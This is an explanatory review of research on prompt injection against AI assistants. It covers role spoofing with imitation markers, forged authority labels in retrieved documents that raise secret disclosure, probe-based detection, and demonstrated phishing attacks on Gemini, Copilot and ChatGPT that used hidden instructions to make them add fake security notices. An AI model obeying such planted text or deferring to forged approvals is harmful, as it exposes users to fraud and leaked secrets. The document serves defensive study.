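| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

Claude Opus 5 had a low injection rate, but it carried out the same requests no more often for the real user. The low rate therefore seems to reflect caution about the requests themselves rather than resistance to planted text. Its rate for planted requests was slightly over 100% of its rate for the user's own, but the difference is within the margin of error and doesn't show that it favors planted text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 carried out planted requests noticeably less often than the user's own, though still more than half as often.

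The experiment favoured the attacker by assuming that the planted text reached the model unescaped. Many tools automatically escape text, which means they rewrite characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that software doesn't treat them as formatting. Even so, the tokenizer split the imitation markers into ordinary tokens, so no planted text contained a real special token.

Edelman and colleagues also tested escaping. In YAML, AgentDojo's default format for tool results, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack didn't succeed against Claude Opus 5. In JSON, another common format, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping helped in one case, but a company can't rely on it to keep a model from taking document text for the user's words.

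Many of AgentDojo's planted requests are suspicious no matter who makes them, so the researchers built a second testbed from everyday tasks. It covered bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and each task required the assistant to look something up and then take one action. The user's and the attacker's requests came from the same pool, so a model couldn't reject the attacker's requests just for being unusual. Some tasks, such as wiring an invoice total to an outside account, would still be plainly harmful if an attacker requested them.

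The planted request succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five of the six models, including all three Claude models from the first experiment. The attack success rate was lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, but its 96.3% ratio in AgentDojo shows that its resistance isn't consistent. The tools were simulated and the attacks deliberately designed, so these figures don't indicate how often a real office assistant would fail. But all six models chose the correct action more than 95% of the time without an attack, which shows that a model can be reliable at ordinary work and still act on a stranger's request.

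### Misleading content and imitation markers

The attacks in both testbeds combined a user's style with imitation markers. To find out which misled the models, Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who Said What". They gave a model a finished conversation, picked a phrase that appeared only once, and asked whether the message containing the phrase was a tool result. The model had no task to carry out and no harmful request to refuse, so a wrong answer couldn't be due to its tendency to help.

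One version placed the contents of several real messages inside a single message, without imitation markers, so that only the content was misleading. The other added imitation markers to messages filled with random web text, which gave no clue about the speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever made mistakes with misleading content, but it did with imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers.

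Ye and colleagues argue that style overrides the label, but these results suggest this depends on the model. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they are only a rough guide to how a particular model identifies speakers.

Edelman and colleagues then examined what happens when developers train a model to resist one of these cues. They built a very small model and put it through simplified versions of the usual training stages. After training on ordinary labelled conversations, the model could be misled by content but not by imitation markers. When they trained it to resist misleading content, imitation markers began to mislead it instead. An attack that combined both cues worked before and after this training.

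The researchers tried the same idea on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger open model, training one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the speaker when the planted text used forms kept out of the training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
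| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

If a developer trained a model against misleading content and tested it only on more misleading content, the model would score perfectly but still be wrong every time someone imitated its own markers. Training on both cues might close this gap, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist the attacks they tested. They are less optimistic that adding examples will teach a model the correct rule, since it could learn another shortcut that also fits those examples.

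Ye and colleagues add that training a model to recognise attacks has a drawback if the model still can't tell who is speaking. If it becomes suspicious of requests to send files, it will also be suspicious when the employee herself asks it to send one.

### Position and obedience to the wrong role

A model can also follow the wrong instruction when the text doesn't imitate a user. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions the same but changed their position, their assigned role and the written label describing their source. They tested 14 open models on harmless conflicts, such as different naming styles for data fields, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

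Which of two conflicting lines a model followed depended heavily on their position. When both lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%, and many models usually followed the later line.

The role had less effect than the instruction hierarchy would require. When a user's line conflicted with one from a tool, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed the user in 69% of the replies that took a side, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off did so in 53%. Across all the tests of two conflicting lines, no model flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.92% of such replies. An employee would therefore seldom learn from the reply that the assistant had followed a document instead of her.

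Laddha and colleagues also put a policy at the start of the system message and a conflicting line later in the input. The Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of these conflicts, while the two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize instructions by role, which may explain much of the difference, although the model families differ in other ways. The instructions were all short and artificial, and none of the models was a commercial service.

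A text's position in the input may affect the model partly by changing which role the model assigns to that text. Ye and colleagues found that the further text was from the start of the input, the less it registered as a system message. Adding genuine system markers later in the input made no difference.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between the system message and the user, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. Across eight models and 41 pairs of requirements, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%. The researchers also put both requirements in the user's message and measured how often replies followed the first one. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which replies followed the system message to measure the effect of the system label.

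Labeling a requirement as a system message, instead of making it the first line of a user message, raised its chance of taking precedence by 45 percentage points in Google's open model Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The label made almost no difference in two other models. For one of these, Gemma-3-27B, a plausible reason is that its chat template has no separate system role.

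Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message least often, but its hidden states contained clear information about the conflict. Before the model wrote its reply, a probe of those states predicted which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged across the two outcomes. Predictions based only on the requirements and their wording reached 80%. In tests with four of the conflicts, the researchers raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53% by adjusting the hidden states.

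This probe predicted which instruction would win rather than who was speaking, so it doesn't show that the model had identified the roles correctly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also didn't test text from tools. Their results still suggest that some failures arise when a model chooses between instructions, and that recognizing roles better might not prevent them all.

In both studies, gpt-oss models gave more weight to the developer's instructions than the Qwen models did. But Ye and colleagues found that in the gpt-oss models, among others, users' messages still registered as user text when given a tool label. A model can therefore learn to rank the roles fairly well and still mistake which role a piece of text came from.

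### Role probes as a defence

The application labels each piece of text, so its labels can be compared with the model's hidden states. If the hidden states indicate that part of a tool result comes from the user, the mismatch is a warning of role spoofing. Ye and colleagues left open whether their probes could detect spoofing, and Edelman and colleagues developed a version for this purpose.

The first detection method was to ask the model itself who had sent a passage. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, identified the problem in every conversation with planted text and raised no false alarms in clean ones. But when the attacker wrote the text to anticipate the question, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The extra questions would also require a lot of computing.

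The new probes read the hidden states directly. The researchers trained them on artificial conversations filled with random tokens, with correct labels and no planted text. A probe scores each token in a tool result and raises an alarm if any token looks too much like text from another role. These probes caught every attack that had defeated the questioning method.

In a broader test, the probes could detect more than 99% of successful role spoofing on each model without a false alarm. They did better than both probes trained on actual examples of planted text and probes built by the method of Ye and colleagues, which used single messages instead of whole conversations. But the test included only about 2,150 clean runs and conversations, so a company whose assistant reads millions of passages might still see false alarms.

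Whoever runs the model has to install the probe, because it needs access to the hidden states. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet would usually depend on the provider to do this.

The probes also detect only role spoofing, so they would not flag a page that merely gives a new account number and claims the finance director's approval.

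## How document text passes as official policy or approval

A model may correctly recognise the contractor's line about the finance director as part of a wiki page and still rely on it, because approvals and policies normally appear in company documents. The contractor therefore doesn't have to make the line look like a message from the employee.

### Orders and authority claims

A planted document can contain an order to the assistant, such as to leave out older payment pages. Or it can contain only an authority claim, such as that the page is the official payments guide or that the treasury team has verified the new account. The claim makes the contractor's number look like the best answer to the employee's question, without telling the assistant to do anything.

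Developers have mostly trained models to resist planted instructions. Models trained on the instruction hierarchy should ignore a fetched page's instructions but may use its facts. "The finance director approved this account" is phrased as a fact, so a model can follow the rule exactly and still accept the claim. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) draws the same distinction, noting that an assistant could ignore a document's attempt to override its instructions and yet accept the document's false account of the task.

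Some planted text both describes the file's status and gives an instruction. In the ConfusedPilot tests, for example, the claim that a file took precedence over all other documents also amounted to an order to disregard them.

### How a document imitates the application's labels

Many applications print labels beside the passages they fetch, such as the source, the date or whether anyone has reviewed the page. These labels help the model to prefer a current policy over an old draft. But if the application writes them in ordinary words, anyone who can edit a page can write them too. For the contractor's page, the model's input might contain these lines:

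| Line in the model's input | Who wrote it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last edit | The application | The file store's record |
| Review status: not reviewed | The application | The file store's record |
| A second review status: approved by finance | The contractor | Nothing |
| The supplier's new account number | The contractor | Nothing |

The model receives only the first column. Splitting fake role markers into ordinary tokens doesn't help here, because the application's own labels are ordinary tokens too.

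*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that when retrieved documents carried authorship labels, models were more likely to credit their answers to documents labelled as human-written, even if a language model had written those documents. The researchers added the labels themselves, so the study didn't test whether text inside a document could pass for one.

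### Zhu's test of false labels

In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Zhu (2026) tested forged labels directly. The attacker can write text that a search may return, such as a support ticket or a wiki page, but can't change the company's standing instructions, the model, the search or the user's question. The document contains a made-up secret, such as a fake access key. The standing instructions forbid the model to reveal the exact values of such secrets, and the user asks for a configuration line that includes one. Zhu then added false labels to the document, such as one calling it an official note or one permitting exact quotation, and counted the replies that reproduced all or part of the secret.

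The study covered six models, generally with 200 samples per condition. Its main measure is lift, the increase in disclosure that a false label causes when everything else stays the same:

lift = disclosure rate with the false label − disclosure rate without it

Qwen3.5-397B disclosed the secret in 68.0% of samples (136 of 200) without a false label, and in 91.5% (183 of 200) with a label stating that policy allowed disclosure, an increase of 23.5 percentage points. A system that leaks this often with nobody attacking it is already unsafe, so a small increase can't by itself show that a model is secure.

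Disclosure depended heavily on the user's wording. Models often answered without revealing the secret when users asked only for a diagnosis or a summary. When users pressed for an exact copy, a false label raised disclosure from 0.5% to 28.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 53.0% to 91.5% on the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash. A label calling the text official raised disclosure from 0% to 10.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Low.

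The set-up is a little odd as an example of theft, since someone who can edit a page containing a secret can usually read the secret already. It is more useful for testing whether a few words in a document can weaken a rule that the application's owner set.

### False labels compared with commands

Zhu also ran the test with conventional planted commands, which tell the model to override its policy or reveal the secret. The documents, questions and scoring stayed the same. The table gives total disclosure rates, including leaks that would have happened anyway.

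| Model | Average, commands | Average, false labels | Strongest command | Strongest false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.0% | 20.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 13.3% | 5.0% | 28.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% | 89.3% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.8% | 96.7% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

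Commands worked better than false labels on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini, but false labels worked about as well or better on the other models. The GLM-4.7 results provide little evidence about either method, because that model usually leaked the secret without any attack. GPT-5.5 hardly ever leaked it.

A company that tests its defences only with commands could overestimate how well they work. Zhu ran the same planted texts through two prompt-injection detectors, one based on DeepSeek and one on Gemini. The DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the commands but only 2.0% of the false labels. The Gemini detector flagged all the commands and 68.2% of the false labels.

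The effect of a label clearly depends on its meaning, not just on the presence of an extra line. On Qwen3.5-397B, a label marking the text as an administrator's guide raised the disclosure rate from 68.0% to 85.5%, and one calling it a trusted reference raised it to 83.5%. With a nonsense label the rate was 69.0%, and with a label forbidding quotation it was 67.0%. On Gemini, most labels produced rates of 0% or 1%, and only the official note stood out, at 13.5%.

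Zhu also tested a mild permission to quote that contained no official-sounding terms. It raised disclosure by 17.5 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 36.0 points on V4 Flash, compared with 20.5 and 29.8 points for the false labels. Permission without any official appearance therefore had a similar effect on these two models. Some of what looks like deference to authority may just be a model using any available justification to do what the user asked.

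The search method also affected the disclosure rate. When Zhu used keyword search over separate paragraphs, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate never exceeded 3.0%, probably because splitting the text often separated the label from the secret. The rate reached 47.0% with a hybrid search that also used embeddings.

### Where the claim appears

If a model judged authority claims by their source, the same claim should have more effect in the company's standing instructions than in a document. Zhu tested this by changing where the claim appeared while keeping its meaning, the secret and the task the same.

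| Where the claim appeared | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| In the application's own text | 15.0% | 87.0% |
| In the document, as a label | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| In the document, as a quotation | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini behaved much as a developer would want. It gave out the value when the application authorised this and ignored the same authorisation when it appeared in a document. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the document's claim of authorisation at least as much weight as the application's. But presenting the claim as quoted text removed its effect completely.

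Gemini's 0% may not be reliable, because its results varied between runs. Zhu built a more realistic pipeline with LangChain, a common toolkit for such applications, and tested two false labels. In one run, Gemini never disclosed the secret with either label. In a later run with the same two kinds of label, it disclosed the secret in 29.0% and 22.5% of samples. Zhu doesn't explain the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro was steadier, disclosing the secret in 34.0% of samples both times with one label, and in 41.5% and then 36.0% with the other.

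The study is a single-author preprint that measures disclosure rather than impersonation. A leaked string doesn't show whether the model mistook the document's label for one from the application. The source test makes this mistake a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Zhu presents the test as evidence about behaviour and doesn't claim to have found a mechanism inside the model.

An authority claim can also appear in the user's own request. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in teams of four cooperating agents. In its impersonation test, a harmful request included a phrase attributing it to someone such as an administrator. In teams where each agent chooses which one takes over next, the agents carried out the harmful action in an average of 82% of cases across the ten models. When the researchers instead planted instructions in tool results,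 these attacks succeeded in an average of 27.4% to 56.4% of cases, depending on how the team divided its work.

The 82% is a poor guide to what the contractor's page could do, because the claim about the administrator was in the user's own message. The models failed to doubt the user, which is different from mistaking a document for a person. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the success to deference, but they didn't test the same requests without the claim, and plain malicious orders in the user's message succeeded 81% of the time in another kind of team. The ten models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by now.

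### Zhu's defence results

The most obvious defence, a general warning that documents may be untrustworthy, raised average disclosure on Qwen3.5-397B from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests that the warning may have drawn attention to the sensitive text.

On DeepSeek V4 Pro, Zhu compared the warning with three ways of marking the boundary between the application's text and the document's:

| Change to the model's input | Average disclosure under attack |
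|---|---|
| None | 20.67% |
| General warning | 13.17% |
| Delimiters marking the document as untrusted | 4.00% |
| Separate structured parts for instructions and data | 0.00% |
| Separate channels for the application and the document | 0.17% |

With "separate channels," the application keeps its own labels apart from the document's and tells the model that nothing in a document can change policy. In another test on the same model, this cut disclosure from 19.0% to 0.2% for false labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% for commands. The rule identifies which labels to distrust by where they appear, while a general warning leaves the model to work that out.

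The separation still consists of text that the model has to follow, and some models didn't follow it. In the tests with hybrid search, the disclosure rate with separate channels was 0.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20.5% on Qwen3.5-397B, 75.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 91.5% on GLM-4.7. Zhu tested simple versions of these techniques, some of them modelled on published defences, so the figures don't show how the full defences compare.

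Redaction after retrieval doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because software replaces the secret with a placeholder before the model receives the text. Disclosure fell to 0.0% on both models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini, including in the run where Gemini had leaked. A company can redact passwords and access keys, which an assistant seldom needs to repeat, but not the supplier's account number, because the employee asked for it.

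### How models respond to rank and source

The models in Zhu's study could go wrong by breaking a rule. In the supplier example, no rule stops the assistant from giving an account number, and the danger is that it will treat the wrong one as correct. Several studies of plain factual questions are closer to the supplier example.

Kumar and Chopra took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a one-line note saying, without evidence, that a verified source gave a different, wrong answer. Seven of the eight models changed between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of their correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 0.6%, although the researchers could score only about 77% of its replies. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most.

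The same wrong answer usually had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert than when a source endorsed it. For Grok-4.20, the source's endorsement raised the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, and the user's raised it by 0.8. Developers have worked to stop models from simply agreeing with users, but this difference suggests that the work doesn't carry over to documents.

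To see whether the two kinds of deference are separate inside a model, Kumar and Chopra averaged its hidden states over prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted the average for prompts without an endorsement. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction v. They then removed from each hidden state h the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4). The researchers found a second direction for users' endorsements in the same way. In three of the open models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the false source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11. Removing the source direction also helped when the endorsement appeared in a block formatted as a retrieved document, though the researchers didn't run a live search or let the models act on their answers.

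Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) had less success with such repairs in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three small open models medical questions with wrong hints from people of different rank, and the models deferred more to higher ranks. They traced this to a late layer where the correct answer faded from the hidden states. Adjusting those states along an averaged direction did little to restore it. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other outright, but it is too early to count on a simple internal fix.

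Other signs of authority have similar effects. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models object less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that citations made models less accurate, even on claims they would otherwise have judged correctly.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models handle two documents that disagree, as the contractor's page and the real supplier page do. They invented both the facts and the sources so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. If colleagues innocently copy the contractor's number into other pages, the repetition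 might lead an assistant to choose that number over the one on a page it would normally prefer.

### When deference is correct

An assistant that ignored every official-looking document would be useless in an office. A company's payments policy, for example, is a document that probably lists who approved it and certainly contains instructions, such as to call a supplier before changing its bank details. Employees want the assistant to take both the approval and the instructions seriously.

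Deference also makes models more accurate when the authority is right. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a line in which someone of a stated rank endorsed one of the answers. Endorsements from higher ranks generally raised accuracy more when correct and lowered it more when wrong. A small DeepSeek-R1 model scored 54.3% on one set of medical questions without an endorsement. A board-certified physician's endorsement raised its accuracy by 38.1 percentage points when correct and lowered it by 35.6 points when wrong. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered it by only 1.9 points.

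These figures allow a rough calculation of when trusting the physician pays. If the physician is right with probability p, regardless of the question, the expected change in accuracy is:

38.1p − 35.6(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about 0.48. A physician who is right 90% of the time would add almost 31 points, so it is sensible for a model to learn to trust physicians.

The calculation fails for a planted document because the contractor chooses where to type the finance director's name, and he will put it on pages where the information is wrong. A claim of approval is worth trusting only to the extent that people without authority can't produce it. If every employee and contractor can edit a wiki page, the word "approved" on it shows only that one of them typed it. If only the treasury team can edit a folder, a page's presence there is some evidence of treasury's approval,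 regardless of the page's wording.

So the assistant should often use the policy's contents without accepting the document's claims about its own status. It can truthfully report that a wiki page attributes an approval to the finance director, without telling the employee that the director approved the account. This matters more when the stakes are higher, since a forged page about bank details can cost the company a large payment, while one about the canteen's opening hours does little damage.

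Kumar and Chopra recommend testing both whether a model rejects false claims and whether it still uses correct evidence. A small study by Bronder (2026), *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, shows why the second test is necessary. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item and allowed it to abstain. When a tool result contained a false record, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials. Adding details to the record, including a label saying it was unchecked, barely changed this result (15 of 24). But the model also became more hesitant, and its correct answers from true records fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

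In an earlier run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking the code against a reliable source. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code, even in the 96 where the planted record was wrong. The two runs differed in other ways, and both used one artificial task, so they don't measure how much the tool helped. In the supplier example, the equivalent check would be looking up the account number in the supplier register, which the contractor can't edit.

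## How the assistant speaks in someone else's name

If nobody looks up the account number in the supplier register, the company depends on the employee's judgement. She has only the assistant's reply to help her decide whether to send the money, because she doesn't see the passages that the search fetched or their labels.

### From the model's reply to the screen

A model's reply is plain text, commonly written in Markdown, a notation in which a few typed symbols stand for a heading, bold type, a link or an image. The application turns those symbols into the finished layout. It shows a sentence copied from the contractor's page in the same typeface and panel, and under the same product name, as a sentence the model composed. Copied text can even become more prominent than it was in the original. For example, a line of small print at the foot of an email can appear as a bold warning with a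 link to click.

The model can follow a planted instruction to add text to its reply, usually in the attacker's words. It can also repeat a document's claim in its own words as part of an ordinary summary. The employee usually can't tell from the screen which of these happened, or whether either did.

What she sees can take four forms, which differ in whose words she believes she is reading.

| What appears on her screen | Whose words she takes them for | What she may do next |
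|---|---|---|
| A security notice below the summary of an email | Microsoft's, or her IT department's | Follow a link or call a number |
| A statement that the finance director approved the new account | The director's | Pay without asking |
| A draft note to the treasury team in her usual style | Her own | Send it, so that treasury takes it for her request |
| A recommendation to update the supplier's bank details today | The assistant's, working for her | Treat the attacker's request as her next task |

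Security researchers have produced the fake notice on three large commercial assistants: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### A false warning from Google

In July 2025, 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI systems, published one about the version of Gemini in Google's office software. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email containing an instruction to the assistant in zero-size white text, which the recipient sees as blank space. When she clicks the button to summarise the email, Gemini reads the underlying code, including the hidden instruction. It ends its summary with a warning that someone has compromised her Gmail password, and gives a phone number to call.

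The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. The fraud happens on the phone, where the victim believes she is speaking to Google's support staff.

Figueroa attributes the result partly to a tag that marked the hidden text as coming from an administrator. He believes Gemini gives text with that tag priority over ordinary text. That fits what Zhu found about false labels on some models, but 0DIN didn't test the same email without the tag or count how often the attack worked. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but each victim would have to ask for a summary and act on it.

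According to IT Brew's *In summary* (2025), neither a Google spokesman nor Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had yet seen attackers use tactics like these. Xu also doubted that attackers need invisible text, since a visible instruction in a 20-page email might go just as unnoticed.

### Permiso's tests of Copilot

The security company Permiso tried a similar attack on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* covers three places where an employee can ask Copilot to summarize an email: the Summarize button in Outlook, the chat pane beside the message in Outlook, and Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings. An employee would see all three as Copilot, but they behaved like different products in the tests.

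The researchers began with a short email containing a conspicuous order to add a harmless catchphrase to the reply. Copilot recognised the text as suspicious and refused to summarise the email. They then buried the order in a longer email with realistic business content, and the results varied by interface. The Summarize button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the order or refused to answer, but followed the order with some email programs. Copilot in Teams followed the order most readily, writing a normal summary and adding the attacker's text at the end.

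Permiso then replaced the catchphrase with the kind of message a criminal might use. The output began with an accurate, businesslike summary of the email, followed by a heading that called for action, a notice of a sign-in from an unrecognised device, and a link for securing the account. The accurate summary probably makes the false notice more convincing, because a reader who checks the summary against the email will find that it matches.

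Copilot could also draw on the victim's other files and messages. In one test, the planted text led it to write that it would look up the last two Teams messages with a named colleague. Permiso saw cases where such material ended up in the attacker's link, so a click could send it to the attacker. The researchers caution that theft isn't guaranteed and would depend on the user's permissions, how the program handles links and the company's other controls. The same lookup could make a fake notice more believable if the notice mentioned a real colleague or project.

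According to Permiso, Microsoft reproduced the behaviour on January 28, five days after the report, and began working on a fix. It finished distributing the patch to all affected interfaces on March 11. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and credited Permiso's Andi Ahmeti with discovering it.

The post offers demonstrations but no success rates. It describes Teams as the most cooperative interface without giving the number of attempts behind the comparison, and a different set of emails might have changed the order. It also reports no new tests after the patch. Permiso says Microsoft traced part of the problem to how certain programs displayed replies and handled links. Fixing that can stop a click from sending data out, but a false sentence could still appear in the summary if the model keeps writing it.

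### ChatGPhish

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, shows that an attacker can avoid a company's mail filters by planting text on a web page that the victim opens herself. The researchers added instructions to the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then used a menu option in the Firefox browser to have ChatGPT summarise the page. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice, with a live link, saying that someone had added a new device to the user's account. It did the same with an ordinary web page that the researchers had built, so the result didn't depend on GitHub. Firefox wasn't at fault either, since it only passed the page to ChatGPT.

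Nothing in the reply showed that the notice came from the page. ChatGPT's website also loaded and displayed images from addresses in the planted text. In one version the image was a QR code. An employee who scans it opens the link on her phone, where the browser on her work computer can't warn her about a suspicious site. Loading an image also reveals the reader's network address and when the answer appeared, so an attacker can confirm that a target has read the page through ChatGPT.

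OpenAI's response differed from Microsoft's. According to Permiso, OpenAI first marked the report as impossible to reproduce. After the researchers sent more detail, it classed the report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. The duplicate label doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem, and Permiso mentions no fix.

The ChatGPT tests match the supplier example less closely than the Copilot tests do, because ChatGPT was reading a page the user had opened rather than searching a company's files. Permiso expects the attack to work on internal portals too, but it tested only the two kinds of page described here. As with Copilot, it demonstrates the attack but doesn't report success rates.

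### False reports of approval

None of these demonstrations made an assistant report that a manager had approved something. That output needs less trickery than a fake notice, because ordinary summarising can produce it. The assistant might describe the contractor's page in any of these ways:

- According to a wiki page that a contractor edited on Monday, the finance director has approved the new account.
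- According to the wiki, the finance director has approved the new account.
- The finance director has approved the new account.

Each version is shorter than the one before, and people ask for summaries because they want something short. The middle version omits the contractor, and the last also omits the wiki, so the director appears to be the only source.

A false approval is useful to a thief because many companies have no second check. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian government's cyber security centre, which says criminals often target small businesses because payment approvals and account changes there often rely on trust and email instead of independent verification. In such a company, an employee who reads that the director has approved the account may have all the confirmation anyone would normally ask for.

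### Drafts in the user's style

Assistants that write emails can imitate the person they write for, which helps employees who want replies that sound like them. In Barracuda's staged fraud, Copilot copied an employee's style. Chadha adds in *Your email knows where your money is* that Copilot based the message to the chief executive on an ongoing conversation.

The testers typed their requests into a hijacked account, so the test is evidence of how well Copilot can imitate people, but not of what a planted document can make it do. Bhatt and colleagues describe the closest case that uses planted text, in which hidden instructions in Bob's email shape the reply Alice's assistant drafts for her.

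In a case like Alice's, two people would have to miss the problem. Alice sees the draft before it goes out, unless the assistant can send messages from her account by itself. She will probably check whether it answers Bob and sounds like her, and it may do both. Bob, or a colleague in treasury, then receives a message from her real address, written in her style. The usual advice for spotting a forged email is to look for a strange address or an unfamiliar tone, which doesn't help either of them here.

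### The attacker's request as the assistant's advice

In the remaining kind of output, the assistant presents the attacker's recommendation as its own, without naming anyone. In the seller experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, simulated shoppers received the seller's preference as their own assistant's suggestion.

This is also the output for which there is evidence from real crime. On October 7, 2026, Barracuda published research on a phishing campaign whose emails addressed the employee and her AI assistant separately. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like internal correspondence because it had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and it came from a public-sector domain whose good reputation helped it get past the filters. It carried a password-protected attachment for the employee, which email scanners have trouble inspecting, and gave the password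 in the message. It also contained hidden text for the assistant. If the employee had passed over the email, this text could lead the assistant to describe it to her as legitimate or urgent.

Barracuda's real-world examples also include an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising assistant to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. Arntz (2026) observes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the attacker wants the assistant to present the fraudulent request as its own recommendation, not just repeat it. An employee who reads that a supplier has asked to change its bank details may question the request, but if the change appears on her to-do list for today, she may assume that somebody has already verified it.

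These emails show that attackers are writing hidden text for assistants, but they are much weaker evidence that it works. Barracuda didn't state how widespread the campaign was, and the published accounts describe what the text could make an assistant do but report no case in which an assistant did it or an employee paid. Arntz adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how a tool extracts an email's content. In the Gemini and Copilot studies, researchers watched the assistants produce the false output, but they had written the emails themselves. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, notes that Permiso's findings don't indicate widespread use by criminals.

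### What a summary leaves out

People judge a message partly by who sent it and where it appears. If the fake sign-in notice stood in plain type at the bottom of an email from an unknown company, the employee would see the sender's address and might wonder why Microsoft's security team was writing below a stranger's signature. In the summary panel, she sees the same notice without the address or signature, inside Microsoft's own software, where a message from Microsoft would not seem out of place.

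Employees also lose tone as a clue. If a supplier who has written cheerful, misspelt emails for six years suddenly demands payment in formal English, the employee should be suspicious. But the model rewrites both kinds of email in the same even prose, so the employee doesn't see the change. Even if the model copies the attacker's words exactly, as Gemini did, the employee has little to compare them with, because automated security notices sound much alike.

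The loss is greater when she asks about her whole inbox. The assistant combines twenty emails from different senders into one list, where a stranger's request can appear between two from her manager. Arntz describes an employee who ignores a suspicious email and later finds it on her to-do list, marked urgent by a tool she trusts.

All of this can happen without a flaw in the model. A summary is supposed to leave out greetings, signatures and layout, and leaving them out does no harm when the emails are honest. So an assistant that had learned never to obey planted instructions would still remove much of what the employee needs to judge a false claim.

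### When a citation helps

A link to the source can restore some of this. If the sentence about the director's approval links to the wiki page, and the page shows who last edited it, the employee can find out in a few seconds that a contractor wrote it.

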